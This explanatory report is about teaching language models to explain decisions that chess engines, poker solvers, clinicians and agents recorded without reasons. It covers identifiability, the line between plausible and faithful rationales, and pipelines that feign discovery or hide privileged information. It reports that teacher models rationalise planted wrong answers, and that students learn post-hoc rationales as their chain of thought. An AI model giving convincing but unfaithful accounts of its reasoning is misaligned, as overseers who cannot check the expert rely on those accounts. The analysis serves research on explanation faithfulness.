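# Teaching language models to explain expert decisions recorded without reasons

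## What is missing from a record of states and actions?

Many strong decision-makers leave a record of what they did but not why. Chess engines and poker solvers are the clearest examples, but robot controllers and clinicians whose orders a hospital logs do this too. Researchers have begun to train language models to write the missing explanations so that people can learn from these experts or check them, and because written reasoning is useful training data for language models. However, an explanation can be easy to believe and still have little to do with how the expert decided.

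One chess position shows how little a record holds. *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a sample from its dataset, MATE. White, to move, has a queen on b3, a knight on c3 and rooks on a7 and a1. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h6, a queen on c6, a knight on f6, and rooks on c8 and d8. The best move is queen takes f7, check. A log of that decision would consist of two short strings. The first, 2rr2k1/R4pp1/1pq2n1p/8/3p4/1QN1P3/1P3PPP/R5K1 w, gives the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a one-line code for chess positions. The second, b3f7, gives the squares the queen left and reached.

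A learner needs explanations that neither string contains. The king can't take the queen because the rook on a7 guards f7 along an empty rank. Whether the king steps to h7 or h8, the queen takes on g7 with mate. Capturing on f7 with the rook instead would let Black's queen come to c4, after which the queens come off and there is no mate. A strong enough player can work all this out from the board, but none of it is in the log. The log is also consistent with other explanations. For example, Black's pawn on d4 is attacking White's knight, so a commentator might write that White had to act at once. The next section covers whether actions alone are ever enough to choose between such explanations.

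### The terms

A *state* is the situation in which someone must decide, here the position with White to move. An *action* is the choice made in that state, here queen takes f7. A *policy* is a rule, explicit or not, that gives an action or a probability for each action in every state. The notation π(a | s) means the probability of action a in state s. A chess engine has a policy even though nobody could print it out in full. A *demonstration* is a recorded state together with the action the expert took in it. A *silent expert* is an expert whose good decisions are recorded without reasons in words. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "silent expert" to poker solvers and robot planners, and *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) applies it to chess engines.

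A *rationale*, or explanation, is a text in ordinary language that gives reasons for an action. "The rook guards f7, so the king cannot take, and mate follows on g7" is a rationale. A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes before it commits to an answer or action. The two can look identical, but a chain of thought comes before the action and may influence it, whereas anyone can write a rationale afterward.

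The *student* is the language model being trained. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it further on example texts that it should reproduce. If each example consists of a state followed directly by the expert's action, the procedure is called *behaviour cloning*. Training then adjusts the student to raise the sum of log p(a | s) over all the demonstrations, and this sum has no term for the expert's reasons. If the student gives queen takes f7 a probability of 0.1, the penalty on that example is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1.

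Cloning can reproduce an expert's policy very well. Yang and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion parameters to output a solver's betting probabilities, with no reasoning text, in a small poker game of 4,032 distinct situations. The model was nearly unbeatable. Its exploitability, which measures how much a perfectly prepared opponent could gain against it, was 0.003, where zero is ideal. But it did not learn to explain its bets. To fine-tune it on explanations as well, someone would first have to produce them, because the record doesn't contain any.

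### How an engine and a solver reach a decision

A chess engine searches through candidate moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, and scores the positions it reaches. The score is measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and can be converts to an expected win rate. The engine then works backwards, assuming each side plays its best continuation, and drops branches that can no longer change the result. Besides a move and a score, it returns a *principal variation*, the sequence of best moves for both sides. In the position above, MATE gives the line queen takes f7, king to h8, queen takes g7 mate.

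Engines get their scores in different ways. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a formula its designers wrote by hand. Current engines use neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has networks that can play at a near-superhuman level without search, by mapping the board directly to a probability for each legal move. An expert of this kind may have no line of calculation to report.

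Poker needs a different method because the players cannot see each other's cards. The standard one is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which the solver repeatedly plays against itself. For each combination of a player's own cards and the betting so far, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy. In the next round, it plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If the only positive totals are 3 chips for calling and 1 chip for raising, it calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

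That equilibrium is usually a *mixed strategy*, which assigns probabilities to several actions in the same situation, because an opponent could predict a player who always did the same thing. A solver might fold a certain hand 70 percent of the time and call 30 percent. A log of one deal shows only whether the player folded or called, not these probabilities. Estimating the 70 percent with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 84 visits to exactly the same situation, and Flop Hold'em, the largest game that Yang and colleagues tested, has around a billion situations.

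### Kinds of access to an expert

Methods for learning explanations therefore start from very different material, even where the papers all describe the expert as silent.

| What the learner receives | Example | What an explanation would still need |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Queen takes f7 | Alternatives, consequences, reasons |
| A probability for each action | Fold 70%, call 30% | Why these proportions |
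| A principal variation | Queen takes f7, king h8, queen takes g7 mate | The other defence (king h7) and the rejected moves |
| A search tree | All the lines examined, with their scores | Which few lines settled the matter, and why |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside a chess network as it processes the board | What the numbers stand for |

In the table, only the single action gives a bare state–action pair. Everything else adds a substantial amount of information about the expert. The version of Leela that Bhaskar and colleagues connect to a language model has 15 layers, each computing 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so one position yields close to a million numbers, while the log records only one move. Their training procedure also uses Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, to catch mistakes.

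The difference matters when a method moves to a new field. In poker, Yang and colleagues score the student against the solver's full set of probabilities. In a simulated cube-stacking task, their demonstrations held only one action per state, so they had to use a hand-made score for how closely two actions agree. It gave full marks for the right type of action on the right cube within a centimetre of the right place, and 0.1 for the right type of action alone. A hospital log has the same limitation or a worse one, because nobody can repeat a clinician's decision about last year's patient to get more information, as one can by running Stockfish again on an old game to get the principal variation.

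### Data that do contain reasons

The missing reasons can be collected from people, and researchers did this well before the recent work on silent experts. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to think aloud while they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The players uploaded their recordings to a transcription service and matched their own remarks to their moves. This produced only 225 pairs of action and rationale. From these the group wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, and they trained a neural translation network on the grammar's output. On three game maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule in 69 to 80 percent of test cases, compared with at most 20 percent for always choosing the most common rule.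 However, the paper acknowledges that the network was learning to reproduce a grammar.

A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), replaced the synthetic sentences with players' own speech. Its version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after every action, turned on the microphone and transcribed what the player said. Sixty players supplied just over 2,000 samples for a game with five possible actions.

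Forums and video channels offer far more text, with less control over it. Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, gathered 298,008 moves with comments from 11,578 games annotated by members of the site GameKnot. The group estimated that 31.2 percent of the comment sentences give a plan or a rationale, such as "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5 and prevent Bb5." The estimate is rough because it comes from a classifier that was right on 65 percent of held-out comments in this category. Much of the rest describes the move ("An attack on the queen") or is general chat. The group left the rationales out of its models because it judged them so varied that they would be extremely difficult for a model to reproduce. It trained on descriptions, judgments of quality and comparisons instead.

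Spoken commentary is hard to match to the moves it describes. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) introduces a collection of 1,900 narrated games from one YouTube channel, about 500 hours of video. Nothing in the videos marks which words belong to which move, so the pipeline had to transcribe the speech, line up the timestamps with the moves, have a language model label the moves each passage refers to, and throw out passages in which the order did not match the game.

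MATE adds explanations to around a million chess positions, but no expert looked at most of them. Its experts include Yifan Hou, a four-time women's world champion and co-author of the paper. According to the paper's method section, the experts wrote rules for deciding which of five strategic themes applies to a position (material, piece activity, pawn structure, space, king safety). Each theme has about 20 set phrasings, so the dataset has roughly a hundred ways of stating a strategy. Stockfish supplied the tactical lines, and the paper describes the pipeline as automatic. The 2024 abstract describes the moves as annotated "by chess experts", but the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 omits those words.

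The opening example shows this. The strategy label on queen takes f7 is "Offer a piece to unblock a file or diagonal around the enemy king". White is not offering anything, because Black cannot legally take the queen, although the label sounds like chess. The remark on the alternative, rook takes f7, is that White trades a lower-value piece for a higher-value one, but in the line next to it the players exchange queens.

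Wang and colleagues report a large benefit from the annotations. A model fine-tuned to choose between two moves was right 63.5 percent of the time with no explanations and 95.2 percent with both strategy and tactics. However, those explanations were included in the question during both training and testing. A model that reads "Checkmate!" beside one of two moves is given the engine's conclusion, so its score is little evidence of whether it could produce a reason itself. When a fine-tuned model wrote the strategy labels, GPT-4o used them to choose the right move 51.0 percent of the time, which is about chance.

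More money would buy more commentary, but none above the commentators' own level. Bhaskar and colleagues count 1,899 chess Grandmasters in the world as of October 2026, and the best engines are stronger than all of them. A Grandmaster who annotates an engine's move has to infer the reason for it, often using the engine's own lines as a guide. Forum members had an easier task because they explained moves they had chosen themselves, but those moves are only as good as the members. Language models write explanations cheaply, but the same limit applies to them at a lower level of skill. Bhaskar and colleagues spent $652.35 on explanations of 15,000 positions from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, and kept 8,602 after checking that the recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake.

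### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful* if it correctly describes what determines the decisions of the policy being explained. We have to say whether that policy is the expert's or that of the student writing the text.

The rationales in the Frogger work were meant to be plausible and "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They could hardly have reflected it, since people supplied the words for moves made by a program that had not learned to play as people do. Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 adults videos of three robots that differed only in what they said. The robot with human-sounding rationales received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, a result that could only reflect the wording because all three robots behaved identically.

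That may be enough for a game or a toy, but not for a person who oversees an expert they cannot match. Such a person cannot judge the action on its merits, so they rely mostly on the explanation, and a text selected for being convincing would convince them just as well if the action were bad. Wang and colleagues print three language models' answers to the opening position, and two of them show the problem on a small scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right move but called it a queen sacrifice, in line with the false label. o1-preview rejected the same move in a confident, well-organised analysis, claiming that Black's pawn on g7 prevents the mate, although the queen can capture that pawn. A club player can find both errors by looking at the board. Someone reading the reasons for a drug dose, or for a move that rests on a search far deeper than any human could follow, cannot check them this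 way. They would need evidence of faithfulness that does not require them to outperform the expert, which the tests described later in the report try to provide.

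## Can an expert's reasons be recovered from its actions?

Actions alone do not single out an expert's reasons. A record rules out many explanations, but several that contradict each other usually fit everything the expert did. The argument has four premises:

1. The record shows the expert's action in some states but not in others.
2. More than one policy agrees with every recorded action.
3. More than one combination of goals, beliefs and ways of deciding can produce the same policy.
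4. A rationale makes a claim about those goals, beliefs or ways of deciding, and usually implies what the expert would do in other states too.

Two incompatible rationales can therefore both fit the whole record, so we can't tell from the record which is true. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 whenever the expert had at least two options in some unrecorded state. Premise 3 needs more support, because it implies that even a complete record would not be enough to identify the true rationale.

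### Eight patients and sixteen policies

Suppose a hospital log records whether each patient has a fever, a high white-cell count and a cough, and whether the clinician gave an antibiotic or waited. Three yes-or-no features make 2³ = 8 states. A deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such policies. Every patient in this log had either both a fever and a high white-cell count or neither, so the log covers only four of the eight states.

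| Fever | High white-cell count | Cough | Logged order | If fever is the reason | If the white-cell count is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| No | No | Yes | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| No | No | No | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Treat | Wait |
| Yes | No | No | None | Treat | Wait |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Wait | Treat |
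| No | Yes | No | None | Wait | Treat |

The log rules out 240 policies, including the one that treats every patient with a cough. Each of the four unrecorded states still allows two actions, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 policies. "She treats patients because they have a fever" and "She treats patients because their white-cell count is high" predict the same action in every logged case, but different actions for a new patient with a fever, a normal count and no cough. Behaviour cloning can't distinguish the two rules, because both give every logged action a probability of 1 and so get the same perfect training score.

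Now suppose the log covered all eight states and showed that the clinician treats exactly those patients who have a fever. Only one policy fits this log, but she might follow it because she takes fever as a sign of bacterial infection, or because a ward protocol requires antibiotics for any fever. Both reasons would produce the same log. The difference would matter if the ward began giving everyone paracetamol, which lowers temperature, on arrival. A clinician following the protocol would then treat fewer patients, while one looking for infection would turn to other signs.

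Real records are consistent with far more policies. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 states, and a log that covered 100,000 of them would fit 2 to the power of 948,576 policies. Most of these are absurd, but only an assumption about how clinicians decide can exclude them.

### The same problem with goals

Researchers have studied premise 3 most closely for goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a *reward function* specifies the reward for each state or action. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty.

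Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a robot in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, always moves right until it reaches C, then stays there. This behaviour is optimal if C is worth 1 and the other squares are worth nothing, but it is also optimal if C is worth 1, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth nothing. If someone walls off C, the robot has a reason to prefer B to A only under the second reward.

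Ng and Russell's test for such cases, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, is that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each state, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy collects from each state onward. The inequality therefore requires that departing from the policy for one step never leads to a higher total. With γ = 0.9, squares A, B and C have totals of 8.1, 9 and 10 under the first reward and 8.55, 9.5 and 10 under the second, so moving right satisfies the inequality under both. A reward of zero everywhere also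 satisfies it, whatever the robot does.

Ng and Russell suggested getting a single answer by choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it reflects the analyst's preference, and Amin and Singh point out that behaviour in a second environment can refute the reward it selects.

Knowing the exact probability of each of the expert's choices, as one can with a poker solver, does not remove the ambiguity either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed an agent that balances reward against keeping its choices random. With n states and k actions, its reward function contains n × k numbers. The agent's choice probabilities fix only n × (k − 1) of these, because they must add up to 1 in each state. That leaves n free numbers, or 8 out of 16 in the hospital example.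 They correspond to how much the agent values being in each state, so we can't tell an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to using the data alone. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise found that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

So far we have assumed that the expert is optimal, or random in a known way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also lists the case of an expert whose total reward may fall short of the best possible by up to some amount t. Every reward function under which the shortfall is at most t is then a candidate, so assuming a less competent expert, which means a larger t, leaves more candidates.

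Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of competence. They modelled a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Any reward function then fits any policy, because there is always some planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

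Choosing the simplest pair does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function, and found that some useless pairs are very simple by this measure. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Both need little more than a description of the policy, which any correct pair must also be able to generate.

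We also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly. A doctor who wants her patients to recover and chooses well would prescribe the same treatments as one who wants them to stay ill and always chooses the worst way to achieve that.

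These results hold for programming languages in which such manipulations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. They call this a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments, such as that people disagree about what is rational. The reversed-goal result does not depend on the conjecture. They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People presumably share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

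The goal of many silent experts is already known. Programmers built chess engines to win, for example. But a person who asks why an engine took on f7 wants to know what led it to choose that move over others, and the moves alone don't determine that either. A program that searches ahead and a table that stores the program's moves have the same policy, but "it found a forced mate" can be true only of the program, because the table calculates nothing.

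### What narrows the choice

Recording decisions in more states helps with premise 1. Each new state in the hospital log halves the number of policies that fit, so four more would leave one. We still wouldn't know the reasons behind that policy, or how the decisions were influenced by anything the log omits, such as how ill the patient looked. The most informative states may also be rare. Fever and a high white-cell count often occur together, so routine practice supplies few patients with only one of them, who are needed to tell the two rationales apart.

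An *intervention* produces such a case on purpose by changing one feature and leaving the others alone. If we can ask the clinician what she would do for a patient with a fever and a normal white cell count, her answer shows which of the two she is acting on. With a chess engine, we can remove a pawn from the position and run the engine again. The counterfactual tests of explanations described later use the same idea.

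The same approach can recover goals, within limits. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of environments to recover an optimal agent's reward function, except for its scale and an added constant. (Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.) This fails if the agent gets the same reward everywhere, because any behavior is then optimal. For the agents that Cao and colleagues studied, two sufficiently different environments or two different discount rates are enough, provided the reward function is the same in both cases. However, these guarantees require knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if the agent's competence is unknown, watching it in more environments may not help.

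Prior knowledge can do much to identify an expert's reasons, even when the record adds no evidence about them. Suppose clinicians who go by fever are three times as common as those who go by the white-cell count. The odds in favour of the fever rationale are then 3 to 1 before we read the log. Both rationales give the logged orders a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still 3 to 1 afterwards. Relying on prior knowledge may be good enough when we know the profession well, and language models learn a lot of such knowledge from their training text. It is much less reliable for a chess engine that plays better than any human, because we can use human knowledge to infer why a Grandmaster would have made a move, but the engine may have made it for another reason.

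Researchers who have access to more than an expert's actions can rule out rationales that they couldn't rule out from a list of moves alone. If a poker solver at equilibrium folds a hand 70 percent of the time and calls 30 percent, the two actions must be worth the same on average, so "calling would lose money compared with folding" is wrong. With a search tree, researchers can reject any claim that the engine chose a move because of a line it never examined. With a neural network, they can alter the internal numbers and see whether the move changes. But someone still has to work out which of the many lines or numbers mattered and how to describe them.

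### Three things an explanation can be about

The question "Why this action?" can mean why the expert chose it, why it is a good action, or why the student would choose it. The same answer can be true for one of these meanings and false for another.

The text in the opening chess example, "The rook guards f7, so the king cannot take, and mate follows on g7," correctly explains why queen takes f7 is good, as anyone can check on the board. But if the move came from a chess network that plays without search, and experiments showed that the network favours captures next to the enemy king whether or not mate follows, the text would be false about why the expert chose the move. It would also be false about the student that wrote it if the student picked the move because captures with check were usually the right answer in its training examples.

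A player's true reason for a move can also be mistaken. A club player might take on f7 in a different position because she thinks it leads to mate, having overlooked a defence. "I thought it was mate" would be her true reason, even though the move is bad.

The claim that the chess in a text is correct needs different evidence from the claim that the text describes what led the expert or the student to the move. Checking the text with Stockfish tests only the first claim. That is enough for a beginner who wants to learn good moves, but not for someone who has to predict when the expert or the student will fail. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction for goals. Inferred goals need to match a person's real intentions if they are meant to explain the person's motives, but not if they are only used to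 imitate the person.

### Reasons that people give for their own choices

People can be wrong about their own reasons, so a human expert's explanation may be inaccurate, whether they give it when asked or wrote it down at the time. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and virtually all denied that it could have had any effect.

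In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs before a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, instead offering explanations such as "My mother uses Tide".

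Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, without observing their own thinking. The best support in their paper is a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with passages removed. Removing a description of a baby's dirty crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Readers who had not seen the removed passages predicted almost the same pattern of effects that the others reported, so the reports may not depend on the experience of reading those passages.

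This account allows for true reports when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the evidence has limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. Participants also answered seconds or minutes after choosing, so the studies don't show that people could never observe their own thinking.

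More recent work is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as rental homes, and then said how they had decided. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices and compared them with the reports. The weights people said they gave each attribute correlated with the weights the model inferred, with average correlations from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. They also did better than informed observers.

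These studies are good evidence that people can describe some of their choices well, at least in controlled settings with clearly defined attributes. They are weaker evidence that people do this by observing their own thinking. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that accurate reports can also come from inference. The studies checked people's reports against a model inferred from their actions. Experimenters could infer that model because they controlled the options and specified in advance which ways of choosing to consider, and a hospital log offers neither advantage.

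*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking study on different grounds. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and that introspection should be judged only on the process. On this view, a shopper could report her deliberation accurately without knowing that the position of the stockings had influenced it. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but her report still doesn't fully explain her choice. A faithful explanation has to include whatever determined the choice, which for many of these shoppers included the order of the stockings on the table.

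## What happens when a model is shown the action and asked to explain it?

The simplest way to get an explanation of an expert's action is to show a capable language model the state and the action and ask for the reasons. The model will readily write an explanation even if the log is not enough to determine why the expert acted. This explanation can be useful training data, but the model has no more evidence of the expert's reasons than anyone else who reads the log.

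The full recipe has four steps:

1. Take a demonstration from the log.
2. Give the state and the action to a capable language model, the *teacher*, and ask it to explain the action.
3. Store the state, the rationale and the action in that order, without the request that revealed the action.
4. Fine-tune the student to write the rationale and then the action when it sees only the state.

The teacher is shown the action before it writes the rationale, but the stored example puts the rationale first. The student therefore learns to produce a post-hoc rationalisation as its chain of thought. Behaviour cloning raises log p(a | s), whereas fine-tuning on an example with a rationale r raises log p(r | s) + log p(a | s, r). Since the rationale is usually much longer than the action, most of the tokens the student learns to reproduce come from the teacher's rationale.

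A teacher can usually give a reason for whichever action the log contains. In the opening chess example, a teacher shown queen takes f7 can describe the mate on g7. If the log had instead shown White's e3 pawn taking the d4 pawn, the teacher could write that the capture removes an attacker of the knight. That explanation is true and sounds sensible, but White would have missed a forced mate.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test of this tendency in which the experimenters replaced the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. These teachers reached the planted answer about four to five times as often as teachers that worked without a given answer. For example, when the right option was C and the prompt gave A, a teacher would argue for A and explain why that ruled out the other three.

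### The hint in STaR

The recipe goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a method for teaching a model to reason using questions that have known answers but no worked solutions. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and about ten example rationales. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

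In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so the group added a step they called "rationalization". For each failed question, they marked the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a rationale again. In one example from the prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale given is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and a cart makes the most sense. The group then removed the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

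On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 60.0 percent when fine-tuned to answer directly. The loop raised this to 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were 5.8, 10.1 and 10.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from rationales the model wrote without seeing the answer. Rationales written with hints covered only 8.5 percent of the training questions on CommonsenseQA and 0.5 percent on GSM8K. Hints helped more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent after one round.

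Some rationales reached the right answer without giving a reason for it. A typical one stated that the answer must have the property in the question, then asserted that the chosen option had it. Zelikman and colleagues warn that this problem is worse with only two options, because a model can often be right by luck. They had no way to filter out such rationales.

STaR's answers came from a dataset, so there was no expert whose thinking a rationale could misrepresent. The grape rationale only has to be correct about shopping. When the answer is a move by Stockfish or a click by a person, readers may take the same kind of rationale as an account of how that expert decided.

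### Web and robot agents

Developers of agents that control robots, websites and desktop computers often have recordings of successful behaviour that include no reasoning. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 runs in a simulated home from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They gave each run to o3, an OpenAI model, and asked "what reasoning justifies that action choice" at every step. They prompted o3 to put the reason before the action, as in "I need to find XYZ, hence, I should do action A".

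The prompt also told o3 to hide some of the information it had. o3 could use the whole run to plan its explanations, but the text for each step could not assume anything about later steps. It could also see a flag that recorded whether each action had succeeded, but had to write as if it had judged this from the robot's camera image. These rules make the text suitable for a student that won't have access to the flag or later steps, but they also make it an inaccurate account of how o3 reached its explanation.

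The explanations helped the student, a model with three billion parameters. It completed 58 percent of 800 test instructions after training on the actions alone and 65 percent after training on the explanations too. The gain was largest for conditional instructions, such as moving an apple if the fridge is open and an orange otherwise, where success rose from 28 to 42 percent. But success fell from 68 to 64 percent on tasks with three objects to rearrange.

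In one web-shopping experiment, the rationales added to an agent's actions could not have been its original reasons. For *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o browse a simulated shop in an assigned persona and buy an item of its choice. GPT-4o then wrote a customer's request to match the purchase. To add a rationale to each step, the researchers used a prompt that gave the request and the action and ended "Why was this last action taken? Provide a rationale:". The rationale had to explain how the action followed from the request, but the request did not exist when GPT-4o acted.

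After four rounds of exploration, feedback and training, the student, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, still raised its average shopping score from 2.0 to 53.7 out of 100. GPT-4o itself scored 16.5. The rationales were only one part of this procedure, so the improvement doesn't show how much they contributed.

Other groups apply the method to recordings of people using computers. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives the task, the screenshot, the person's action, and the earlier actions along with the thoughts it wrote for them. It then writes what the paper calls the "implicit thought process" behind the action. The person may have had such a thought, but the recording contains only clicks and keystrokes.

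Some developers try to stop the teacher from relying on information the student won't have. The pipeline in *UI-Mate* (2026) keeps the human action fixed and rejects explanations that reveal privileged annotations. It also checks the screenshots, because one taken just before a click may show the cursor already on the target. *GUI-Libra* (2026) lets the teacher choose a different action if it has good grounds, which is useful when the log contains mistakes. It then filters out mismatches between the reasoning and the action.

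*UI-TARS* (2025) hides the action, because a model that knows it may write a thought that fits the action but doesn't reflect the process that led to it. The method instead samples several pairs of thought and action from an early version of the UI-TARS agent and keeps a thought whose paired action matches the recorded one. This prevents the agent from working backwards from the recorded action, but the thought is still the agent's and not the person's.

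### Master Distillation

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, apply the recipe to Stockfish. Their student, C1, learns to solve chess puzzles, which are positions with a single best move. Stockfish searches to a depth of 24 single moves, counting both sides, and supplies the principal variation. The teacher, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, turns this line into an explanation.

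The teacher also gets a list of the pieces and legal moves, the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty rating and tags for its tactical themes, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others. The ratings and tags come from the public database of Lichess, a chess website, and the student never sees them.

The group calls its prompting method "Feigned Discovery Prompting". The teacher has to reason its way to Stockfish's move as if it didn't know the solution. In the printed prompt, the teacher is given the role of a grandmaster and must write 4 to 10 sentences of "natural chain-of-thought analysis" that arrive at the supplied move. It must not mention the engine's scores, the rating, the themes or the fact that it received the solution, although the prompt has no explicit instruction to pretend.

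Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 39,609 of these explanations. They chose the puzzles to include enough examples of rare themes. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 39,585 new puzzles without giving it explanations.

In this second stage, C1 writes 32 answers to each puzzle. An answer gets a reward of 1 if its final move matches Stockfish's and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If 8 of the 32 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below (the algorithm then rescales these numbers). If none is right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The starting model solved almost no puzzles, so it had to learn from the explanations first.

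The test set had 900 puzzles, of which 400 were sorted by difficulty and 500 by theme.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | Gemini-3-Flash | C1 after fine-tuning | C1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (100 puzzles) | 65.0 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
| Intermediate (100) | 59.0 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Advanced (100) | 34.0 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Expert (100) | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| Sorted by theme (500) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 53.6 |
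| All 900 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 48.1 |

This is a large gain for a small model that started near zero. C1 used an average of 178 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 6,418 for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 76.7 percent. A later section on explanations built from search compares C1 with QUEEN, a newer chess model.

Fine-tuning brought C1 level with its teacher, Gemini-3-Flash, at 368 puzzles to 367. After reinforcement learning, C1 solved 66 more puzzles than the teacher overall, a result Tang and colleagues emphasise. C1's whole lead came from the puzzles sorted by theme, and the group had balanced its training data by theme. On the 400 puzzles sorted by difficulty, the teacher was still ahead, by 177 to 165. C1 also learned its moves from Stockfish, which makes it less surprising that it could overtake its teacher.

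To see which parts of the method mattered, the group trained other versions on about 8,000 explanations each. The standard version reached 20.1 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 16.3 percent without the feigned-discovery prompt, 17.3 percent without the theme tags, and 17.6 percent when the teacher was shown several variations instead of only the best. A stronger teacher, Gemini-3-Pro, raised accuracy to 22.8 percent.

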